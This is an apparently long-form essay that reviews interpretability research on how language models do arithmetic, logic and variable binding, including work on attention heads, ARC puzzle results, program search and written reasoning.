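| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the activation for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial fit. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later feed-forward layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark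 could not isolate how the layers build the sum's helix from the other two, which is the step that does the addition.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one path places the sum at about 92, another finds that it ends in 5, and a third finds that it ends in 95. To see how such paths could combine, suppose each one adds 2 to the score of every number that meets its condition:

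| Candidate | Near 92 | Ends in 5 | Ends in 95 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 92 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 195 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only 95 meets all three conditions. After softmax, it is about 7 times (e²) as likely as 195 and about 55 times as likely as 85 or 92. The scores are invented, but they show how a rough estimate can contribute to an exact answer.

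These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model stores numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that use those stored numbers. The last column of the table of angles is a list of heuristics, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be taking its input from the circle with ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons vary periodically with the two numbers and their sum, most often with the same periods as the helix.

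Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much the helix explains. Nikankin and colleagues regard such circular features as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that theirs could be "one method of an ensemble". The helix of the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations.

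None of this is strong evidence that chains of attention heads do arithmetic. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect, and at most four of those 20 could help build the sum. The rest carry numbers to the final position or pass on a finished result. An associationist could instead cite the feed-forward layers, which Nikankin and colleagues interpret as key-value memories that link patterns in the numbers to likely answers. But that would explain addition only if the unknown step that builds the helical representation of the sum is also a look-up.

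Both studies of open models used numbers that the models read as single tokens, so they can't show whether the models have a method for numbers of any length. A transformer can learn such a method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add n-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. But they trained it specifically for addition, whereas a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text.

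Some evidence suggests that language models reuse what they learn. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting the result to February, in one forward pass. It seems to use the same addition mechanism for several tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the same core features for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, and that larger models share more of their circuitry between languages. A collection of unrelated shortcuts would not need to share parts.

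### From a question to a rule to a fact

Attention heads carry out more of the computation in some logic problems. *A Implies B* (2024) examines prompts that state two rules and three facts. In one example, A or B implies C, and D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the question is whether C is true. The shortest proof begins with "A", so the model has to find the rule about C, check the facts about A and B, and choose A before it writes anything.

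Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, wrote a correct proof for about 83% of such problems, and Mistral-7B for about 70%. To find the heads responsible, the researchers compared each prompt with one that asked about E, for which the proof begins with "D". In Gemma-2-9B, they found four families of heads:

1. Rule-locating heads start from the variable in the question and attend to the rule that ends with it.
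2. Rule-moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads attend to the letter that should begin the proof.

The researchers then let 13 heads from these families work normally, while fixing all other heads at their outputs for the question about E. The model still favoured the right letter by 94% of its usual margin. They repeated the test with one family missing each time:

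| Heads working normally | Margin, compared with usual |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 |

A negative margin means that the model preferred the answer to the question about E. Every family therefore matters. The feed-forward layers, except the first, had little effect, which is the opposite of what researchers found for arithmetic. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, the keys used by the rule-locating heads had the strongest effect of all the keys. This is one of the clearest cases of a chain of look-ups by attention heads in a large pretrained model.

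It is less clear that the chain amounts to a rule of logic. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B only on problems with "or", so in the example a head could choose A because it is the true premise, without representing what "or" means. Gemma-2-27B was tested on both "and" and "or", and got 86% of proofs right. It had additional heads that attend to those two words, and swapping one word for the other showed that these heads strongly influence the answer. So the form of the rule affects the choice, at least in the larger model. The researchers did not test longer chains of rules, and they concentrated on the first token of each proof, though they found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads to state a rule later in the proof.

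Transformers can also get good results without this tidy division of labour. Three-layer transformers trained only on these problems were almost perfectly accurate, but their parts were harder to separate. They began working out the answer early, while the large models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question. A model can therefore follow a general procedure without a neat sequence of modules, so the absence of such a sequence from a diagram of heads is weak evidence that the model lacks a general procedure.

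### Heads for true and false

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, vary the relations between items. In a simple case, the prompt says that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and the model must complete "Mary has a kind of" with "animal". To do this, it must match "Mary" with the earlier "Mary" and then go from "dog" to "animal". A harder prompt might name an actor and a painter and then ask about "the artist", so that the match also requires knowledge. Other prompts add a negation. In half of the 384 tasks the model completes a statement, and in the rest it judges one.

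GPT-4, the best of the ten models, averaged 71.5% but scored below 40% when a task required knowledge for both steps and also included a negation. Changing the order of the items in a sentence had much less effect, so the models coped better with changes of wording than with new combinations of relations. Ni and colleagues conclude that the gap between a model's performance on the parts and on the combination grows with scale. They measured a gap of 43% for Vicuna-7B, 44% for Vicuna-33B and 50% for Llama-3-70B. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and the gap for GPT-4 was also 43%.

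In Vicuna-33B, Ni and colleagues traced circuits for eight of the tasks and found heads that signal whether a statement is true. Two heads become active when the pairing in the statement, such as Mary with an animal, matches the pairing in the prompt, and two others when it doesn't. When Ni and colleagues strengthened the heads for the correct verdict and disabled those for the opposite one, average accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. The researchers had to know the correct answer to decide which heads to strengthen, so the gains show that the heads influence the verdict but not that they can produce the correct one on their own.

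A small classifier that used only the activity of the four heads in Vicuna-33B also worked outside these tasks. It reached 87% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and 86% on a collection of true and false statements, with chance at 50% for both. A shortcut that worked only for questions about who owns what would not carry over so well. But the classifier was itself trained, and the model may not use these heads in the same way on the new material. Many narrow ways of detecting truth could also produce the same general signal for "true".

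### When shortcuts add up to a rule

A model that uses heuristics may still have a general rule, because heuristics combined in the right way can form one. Suppose one path always narrows a sum down to ten consecutive numbers, and another always finds its last digit. Neither path can find the sum by itself, but any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with the right last digit, so together the two paths give the correct sum for every pair of numbers.

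In this example the paths combine by AND, meaning that each sets a condition that applies to every sum, and the answer has to meet both. Networks can do this by adding scores, because softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities. Heuristics can also combine by OR, so that each covers only its own cases. The extreme form is a memorised table, which needs 10,000 entries to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and no entry helps with any other sum.

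The more a model relies on rules that always apply, the better it should handle new cases. Most mechanisms mix general rules with partial shortcuts. A path that finds the last digit of a sum might use a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, but each entry would apply to 100 different sums. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe for answers from 150 to 180 covers only some of the possible subtractions, but for those it works together with neurons that track other properties.

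A model can combine unreliable heuristics into more reliable answers. If five heuristics are each right two times in three and err independently, the majority is right 79% of the time. With 25, the figure is 96%. But heuristics that a model has learned from the same text may well fail on the same inputs, in which case these figures don't apply.

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, is a larger example. Beckmann and Queloz describe experiments in which researchers changed the model's internal record of the board, and its next moves were then legal for the altered board. Yet the model also uses many narrow rules, including one that updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. In the last moves of a game, it seems to depend less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler heuristics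 are enough by that point.

Beckmann and Queloz compare these parallel mechanisms to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases, and that this is a reason to trust human understanding more.

That difference matters for trust, but it doesn't show that a model's combined mechanisms fail to implement a rule. If they give the right answer for every input of a certain form, and do so because of that form, a critic needs another reason to deny that the model follows the rule. The discrete-structure view provides one only if it holds that following a rule takes a particular kind of mechanism as well as general behaviour. The associationist must also explain how training arranges a collection of look-ups to cover every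 case, because only then will the collection behave like a rule.

### Changing the content and keeping the form

A general rule and a collection of shortcuts should produce different mistakes. If a model adds by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, a poor estimate should lead to answers that are wrong by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. If it relies on memorised sums, its accuracy should depend on how often each sum appeared in training. Testing the model on larger numbers is also useful, since a neuron that responds only to answers from 150 to 180 does not help with answers in the thousands.

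For logic, the most direct test is to change the subject matter and keep the form. *A Implies B* mostly uses letters in place of subject matter, so the circuit it describes might not control the answer when the premises are about familiar things. Beckmann and Queloz report evidence of this problem in syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it. A model is more likely to accept an argument concluding that all apples are fruits than one concluding that some apples are institutions, even when both are valid.

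That pair does not isolate content, because one conclusion begins with "all" and the other with "some". A cleaner comparison would keep every logical word the same:

- All apples are fruits, and all fruits are plants, so all apples are plants.
- All apples are fruits, and all fruits are institutions, so all apples are institutions.

Both arguments are valid, although the second has an absurd premise. A model that judges validity by form alone should accept both. If it accepts only the first, content affects its answer, but it may still have a circuit that checks form. To find out, researchers could disable the mechanisms that respond to content and repeat the test. If the model then accepted both arguments and still rejected invalid ones, it would have a general procedure that its shortcuts normally override. If it could no longer tell valid arguments from invalid ones, its earlier success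 would have depended on the shortcuts.

In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Jack Merullo and colleagues made a similar separation on a larger scale, between weights that matter for many different inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a text in the prompt. This suggests that reasoning depends more on shared mechanisms than recall does. A shared mechanism can still be a heuristic, though, since a tendency to accept plausible conclusions would also be useful for many different inputs.

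## Program search and reasoning in written steps

A model that relies on a fixed set of mechanisms, whether general or narrow, should fail when a problem needs a procedure outside that set. François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, has argued since 2017 that this is the central weakness of neural networks. He wants computers to search for new programs, and in 2019 he published a set of puzzles called ARC to show why this search is necessary.

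### A database of small programs

In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a transformer as an "interpolative database". Training fits a smooth function to a huge number of examples, and the resulting model stores both facts and small procedures, which he calls vector functions. A prompt works like an address, so a request to explain list sorting in the voice of a pirate retrieves one procedure for sorting and another for talking like a pirate. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied are close to Chollet's vector functions, because they produce a vector that represents a task, such as naming capitals.

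Interpolation works when similar inputs have similar outputs, but in arithmetic they often don't. Adding 1 to 1,998 changes one digit, while adding 1 to 1,999 changes all four. Similar trouble arises with simple codes such as the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) report that language models could solve these ciphers only for shifts that are common online. A program with the shift as a variable would work for any shift.

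Chollet gives two reasons why networks learn approximations. He thinks most programs have no equivalent network of reasonable size, and that even when one exists, gradient descent may not find it. The second reason matters more here, because Pérez and colleagues had already shown that suitable weights exist for any program if the network can produce enough output. Chollet's main example is addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, and he puts the accuracy of language models that don't run code at about 70%.

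The small transformers that Quirke, Exoo and their colleagues trained to add show that this claim is wrong about gradient descent in general, but those models learned little besides addition. The claim is more plausible for models trained on general text, such as Llama, which relies on a bag of heuristics.

Chollet accepts the associationist's picture of what happens inside a network but, like the critics, denies that it is enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he allowed that retrieving a memorised template and filling in new values might count as reasoning. But he said language models lacked the ability to assemble a new program from pieces of old ones when no template fits.

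### Searching for a rule

Each ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids as examples. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects. Here is a miniature puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours and a slash between the top and bottom rows:

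| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 2 / 0 0 |
| Second example | 1 0 / 1 0 | 0 2 / 0 2 |
| Test | 0 0 / 1 0 | ? |

A program search starts from a list of operations. Suppose there are three: M mirrors the grid from left to right, R turns it a quarter-turn clockwise, and C changes every 1 to a 2. No single operation solves the first example, but four of the nine two-step programs do. Two of them combine M and C, in either order, and the other two combine R and C, in either order. The second example rules out R, which would move the left-hand column to the top row. That leaves M and C, so the answer is 0 0 / 0 2.

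The program is exact and works on a grid of any size, and two examples were enough to find it. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 operations, there are 2,500 programs of two steps but more than 15 billion of six. Knoop and Chollet report that a search of this sort won the first ARC competition in 2020 with a score of 19%, and that refined versions had reached 36% by October 2024. They propose combining program search with neural networks, which are good at quick pattern recognition and could use it to narrow the search.

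*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient descent can search for programs. Bonnet works at Ndea, Chollet's laboratory. The model writes a program as a series of tokens, whose meanings it learns, and then executes them one at a time in a loop. In one task, it trained on sequences shifted by one to five places, then had to infer larger shifts from examples. It learned one token that shifts a sequence by one place and another that shifts it by two. For a shift of eight, it used the first token four times and the second twice.

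On three tests of new combinations, this model scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.91 out of 1. A transformer that only read the examples in its prompt scored 0, 0 and 0.13. The new model did hardly better when it used its first guess at the program, and succeeded only when gradient descent went on adjusting the program to fit the examples. Gradient descent can therefore find discrete programs, at least when engineers have built in a discrete vocabulary and a loop. The strong discrete-structure view needs results of this sort, though this one comes from small models and sequences of 20 symbols.

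### Chollet's forecast and the scores

In the June 2024 interview, Patel asked whether the biggest language model in a year's time might score 80% on ARC. Chollet was "pretty skeptical". Average people scored about 85%, he said, while the best system based on a language model had reached 35%. Its developer, Jack Cole, had trained it on millions of artificial puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle. Without that last step, it scored 1 or 2%. Scale alone had improved scores little. According to Chollet's textbook, the models OpenAI released from 2019 to early 2025 grew about 50,000-fold, while their scores rose from 0 to around 10%.

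Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet had told Patel that he would change his mind if models adapted to truly new tasks on the fly. He credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chollet was wrong about the timing and admitted that something had changed, but he explained the change in a way that was consistent with his theory. *Deep Learning with Python* classifies a long chain of written reasoning as a kind of program search, carried out in natural language. On that reading, o3 succeeded by doing what Chollet had recommended. The theory then applies to far less than it did in early 2024, because most leading models now write out their reasoning. It now predicts only that a transformer will fail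 on new problems if it has to answer at once.

Models came to do well on the later versions of ARC too. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder grid puzzles, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2026 the best entry scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). GPT-5.6 had already passed 90% on the first two versions by July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By December, the best model in the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 81.2%.

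Some of the top systems search for programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a set of agents, all running the same open language model, that write, test and revise programs for each grid puzzle. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and the system scored 75.56 without training on the test games.

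The search is much smaller than Chollet and Knoop expected, so the result supports Chollet less than it seems to. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle of the original ARC and test them on the examples, which gave 43%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, and Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Frieder's system had four graphics processors for twelve hours, or 12 minutes of processor time for each of the 240 puzzles in the competition's hidden sets. That is far too little to write millions of programs, so most of the improvement must have come from a transformer making better guesses about which programs to try.

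Models can also solve ARC puzzles without writing explicit programs. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that does this after being trained from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. It got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried the opposite, a program search without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and 31.53% on the competition leaderboard when combined with the best neural entry of 2025.

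Chollet still thinks program search will prove the better foundation. According to Summify's summary of a podcast about the third version of ARC, he attributes the success of coding agents to rewards that a computer can check, such as software tests, and not necessarily to a greater ability to handle new problems. He also predicts human-level general AI by 2030. His textbook defines intelligence as efficiency, meaning the range of new situations a system can handle for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. By that definition, he can accept all of the models' scores and still object that they needed far more data than a person does. That objection may be right, but it concerns how models learn and doesn't show what their attention heads do after training.

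### Thinking on paper

Connectionists had an answer to the demand for discrete structure before Fodor and Pylyshyn made it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton published a chapter on sequential thought in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the movement's best-known book. They argued that people are good at recognising patterns and poor at formal logic, and that they reason formally by using symbols outside their heads. Hardly anyone can multiply 347 by 286 at a glance, but most people know that 7 × 6 is 42, so on paper they can write down the 2, carry the 4 and move on to the next pair of digits. Each step is a familiar association, and the layout on the page shows where to look next.

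Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) restates this argument for language models. With practice, people and models can learn to solve simple cases without writing out the steps, but they internalise an approximation that remains fallible. The essay concludes that symbol systems are useful tools but "not the intelligence itself".

The essay cites evidence that people reason less systematically than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. In one experiment, its author and colleagues taught participants some basic group theory, a branch of algebra, and then asked them formal questions about it. The participants did little better than chance. Professional mathematicians also publish faulty proofs. But errors alone can't show that a mind doesn't use symbols, because a symbol-processing system with an unreliable memory would make them too.

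Its evidence about machines comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system performed at silver-medal level by searching for proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, after people had translated the problems by hand. A year later, a system that worked in ordinary language from start to finish reached gold-medal level. Strict formality was evidently not necessary, although the underlying models had also had a year to improve. The change did not remove symbols either, since a proof in English still consists of words and equations and can include lines such as "let x be a prime number".

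The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide a more direct test, because the same model can play with different access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. Faisal gives a similar comparison for two models in December:

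| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the difference came from what the model could carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports on an earlier version of the model. GPT-6 Astra expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a symbolic shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

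This fits the 1986 chapter very well, but the gain shows only that memory matters a great deal, not that symbols in that memory were responsible. The standard set-up already lets a model carry forward notes of its choosing, and the organisers can't inspect the reasoning that the other set-up preserves.

### What the page does for the heads

An associationist can say that attention heads do the reasoning one step at a time, while the written text stores the intermediate results. A model that writes out the grandmother problem needs one look-up per line, much like the small transformers with iteration heads, so its number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take.

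Written text works like one of Marcus's registers, because writing down an intermediate answer both stores it and commits the model to one name, in the same form that name has everywhere else in the text. Zhang and colleagues' looped model had to learn such a shared form, but written words already have it.

Written reasoning is good evidence for the critics' weak view, which already allows for a model that writes out the structure it needs. It is equally compatible with the weak associationist view, because each line may still come from look-ups. It fits the strong views less well. Look-ups inside the network are not the whole mechanism, as the strong associationist view claims, if performance depends so heavily on discrete symbols outside the network. The critics' strong view holds that engineers must build a symbol system into the network, but evidently they didn't have to.

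How much of the structure comes from outside the model depends on what carries out the steps. When Frieder's agents run a program, a conventional interpreter keeps the variables separate and repeats the loops exactly, so the attention heads don't have to. This is the kind of hybrid system critics have long recommended. When a model writes a proof in English, it carries out the steps itself. People supplied the notation, but the model still has to select what to write, find the relevant earlier line and work out what follows.

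A model that has written down a rule still has to apply it. Suppose the page contains the full rule about grandmothers, with x, y and z, along with the facts about Ann, Bob and Cy. The model has to match x with Ann, y with Bob and z with Cy. A written rule about how to substitute names for letters would itself need applying, a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Written steps make the problem of variable binding much smaller, but at some point the network has to make the substitution within a forward pass.

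### Proofs of open problems

Mathematical results from 2026 make it very hard to maintain that language models only repeat what they have memorised. In one, a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The conjecture held that a map from points to points given by polynomial formulas has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. It is short enough to fit in a tweet, and a computer can check it using only algebra.

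According to Infinite Faculty, a general-purpose model found the counterexample, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Nobody had published the answers, so the models can't have retrieved them. In 2024 Knoop and Chollet held that a language model's performance depends purely on how familiar the task is. That claim is now untenable for models that can write out their reasoning, unless "familiar" covers any problem that combines known techniques in a new way.

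The results are much weaker evidence about mechanism. A computer has checked OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The check confirms that each line follows logically from earlier ones, but it doesn't show whether the model found a line by applying a rule, by recognising a pattern or by trying many ideas and discarding those that failed. Infinite Faculty sees a role for intuition in the year's mathematics and grants that the systems probably wrote equations, and perhaps programs, along the way. According to Faisal, ARC's organisers emphasise that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them, and they are designing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether it can create new ideas.

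GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how poorly success at a proof predicts what else a model can do. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture while still failing at simple puzzle games in the official set-up. Two changes of settings then tripled its game score without changing its weights. An observer could not have determined from the proof or the game scores which look-ups, rules or variables the network was using.

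## Heads and vectors that act like variables

To apply the rule about grandmothers in a forward pass, a model has to keep Ann attached to x and Bob to y. Its attention heads could pass along particular names, so that "Bob" calls up "Ann", or placeholders such as "the first person in the list", which work the same way whoever that person is. Marcus's registers are placeholders of this kind, and critics of associationism doubted that ordinary training would produce them. Since 2023, several research groups have looked for them inside language models.

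### Labels that join a name to a fact

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. A model's weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand appears only in the prompt, so the model has to hold it in its activations. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model does this with labels called binding IDs. The model adds one label to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand", then answers the question by finding the country whose label matches Bob's.

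In their notation, the activations for a person e and a country a in pair number k are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first term in each sum depends only on the person or the country. The second depends only on the pair's number, so it should be the same whichever person and country the pair contains.

If this is right, researchers can move a label without moving the name it is attached to. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' labels by subtracting the average activation for the first country in a prompt from the average for the second. Over 500 samples, the particular countries cancel out. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap the labels, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok. They tried this on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, and counted how often its answers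 still fitted the original text:

| Labels swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the labels on both sides restores the original pairs, so the last row matters as much as the two before it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels also work outside the task they come from. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones they had estimated from the same task or from other tasks. The model got 88% with labels from the same task, 80% with labels from a task about fruit, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with those from a task about short biographies. Guessing would give 33%. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the Pythia and LLaMA families used such labels, though they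 also found a question-answering task that relied on a different mechanism.

A label that fits any person and any country is a good candidate for a placeholder, but it differs from a symbol in a computer program. Mixtures of two labels often work as labels too, and the model confuses labels that lie close together. Because the tasks pair unlike things, such as people with countries, they also can't show whether the labels would distinguish "Ann sees Bob" from "Bob sees Ann".

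Addition is enough here only because a transformer has a separate vector for each token. If everything were added into one vector, the total would be the same whether France had the first label and Thailand the second, or the reverse. Smolensky avoided this problem by multiplying each filler (here, the country) by its role (the label).

### Finding one item among twenty

Feng and Steinhardt's prompts contained two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. The positional mechanism uses a place in the list, such as the second pair. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to one particular word in the text.

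To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of texts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer:

| Place | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second text, saved its vector at the last token and inserted it into a run on the original text. If the vector carries "second place", the model should answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". The model would also answer "pie" if the vector already contained the finished answer, so they ran another experiment to rule this out.

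In a list of 20 groups of three items, position controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers near the start and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from places close to the correct one. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. A formula combining all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the model's next-token probabilities. The mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

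The mask makes pointers necessary for some questions. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't include anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to use "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it, rather than search for a person whose vector contains information about tea.

So these models pass along both placeholders and particular items. "Second place" works for any food or drink, while a search for "Ann" is an ordinary association between a name and what goes with it. The placeholder is the part that becomes unreliable in a long list, which is a difficulty for the critics because a variable in a computer program doesn't get less reliable when the program has 20 of them.

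*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* draws a similar distinction between heads, but its use of "symbolic" can mislead. In the paper, a symbolic head attends to tokens based on their identity, and a positional head based on their position. A head that finds "Ann" by matching "Ann" is therefore symbolic, and an associationist has no reason to object to it. The paper studies transformers trained on two multi-hop tasks with the same structure, one with numbers and one with letters. Success coincided with the appearance of pure heads, which behave in only one of the two ways. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, but the number task needed both kinds.

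### The babies' rules in language models

The patterns that Marcus played to seven-month-olds provide a stricter test, because the prompt contains no pair that links the question to its answer. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on such patterns. Each prompt contains complete examples of a rule, made from random tokens, followed by an incomplete example. After "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", which follow the rule ABA, "ks ixe" should continue with "ks". If the examples followed ABB, it should continue with "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples. An ordinary induction head can't do this, because "ixe" has no earlier occurrence to copy from.

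The researchers proposed that attention heads solve the problem in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third token of each example with the two before it. At the second "iac", they attend to the first. A copying head would bring back "iac", but these heads bring back only its place in the example, which serves as the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They read from the last token of each complete example, find A both times and predict that A comes next.
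3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look for the token that fills A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

To check whether the first two kinds of head carry the variable A or the token "iac", the researchers used prompts that differ in the variable but not in the token. "Iac ilege iac" follows ABA and "ilege iac iac" follows ABB, yet both end in "iac". The unfinished example was "ks ixe" in the ABA prompt and "ixe ks" in the ABB prompt, so the right answer to both was "ks". They then patched a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries tokens, this should change nothing, but if it carries variables, the model should now favour "ixe", which is the right answer to neither prompt. Patching a fairly small number of heads had that effect, in the layers and at the positions the account predicts. For retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule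 the same and swapped the last two tokens instead.

They also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. A head that carries variables should produce similar outputs for any two tokens in the role of A. A head that carries tokens should produce similar outputs for "iac" in either role. These are the correlations between the predicted and the actual patterns of similarity:

| Heads | Variables | Tokens |
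|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The order fits the account, but the symbol abstraction heads still carry some information about the tokens. To test whether the way the heads represent the variable depends on the tokens, Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, then tested it on entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98% of the time for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, so part of each output represents the rule in the same way regardless of the tokens.

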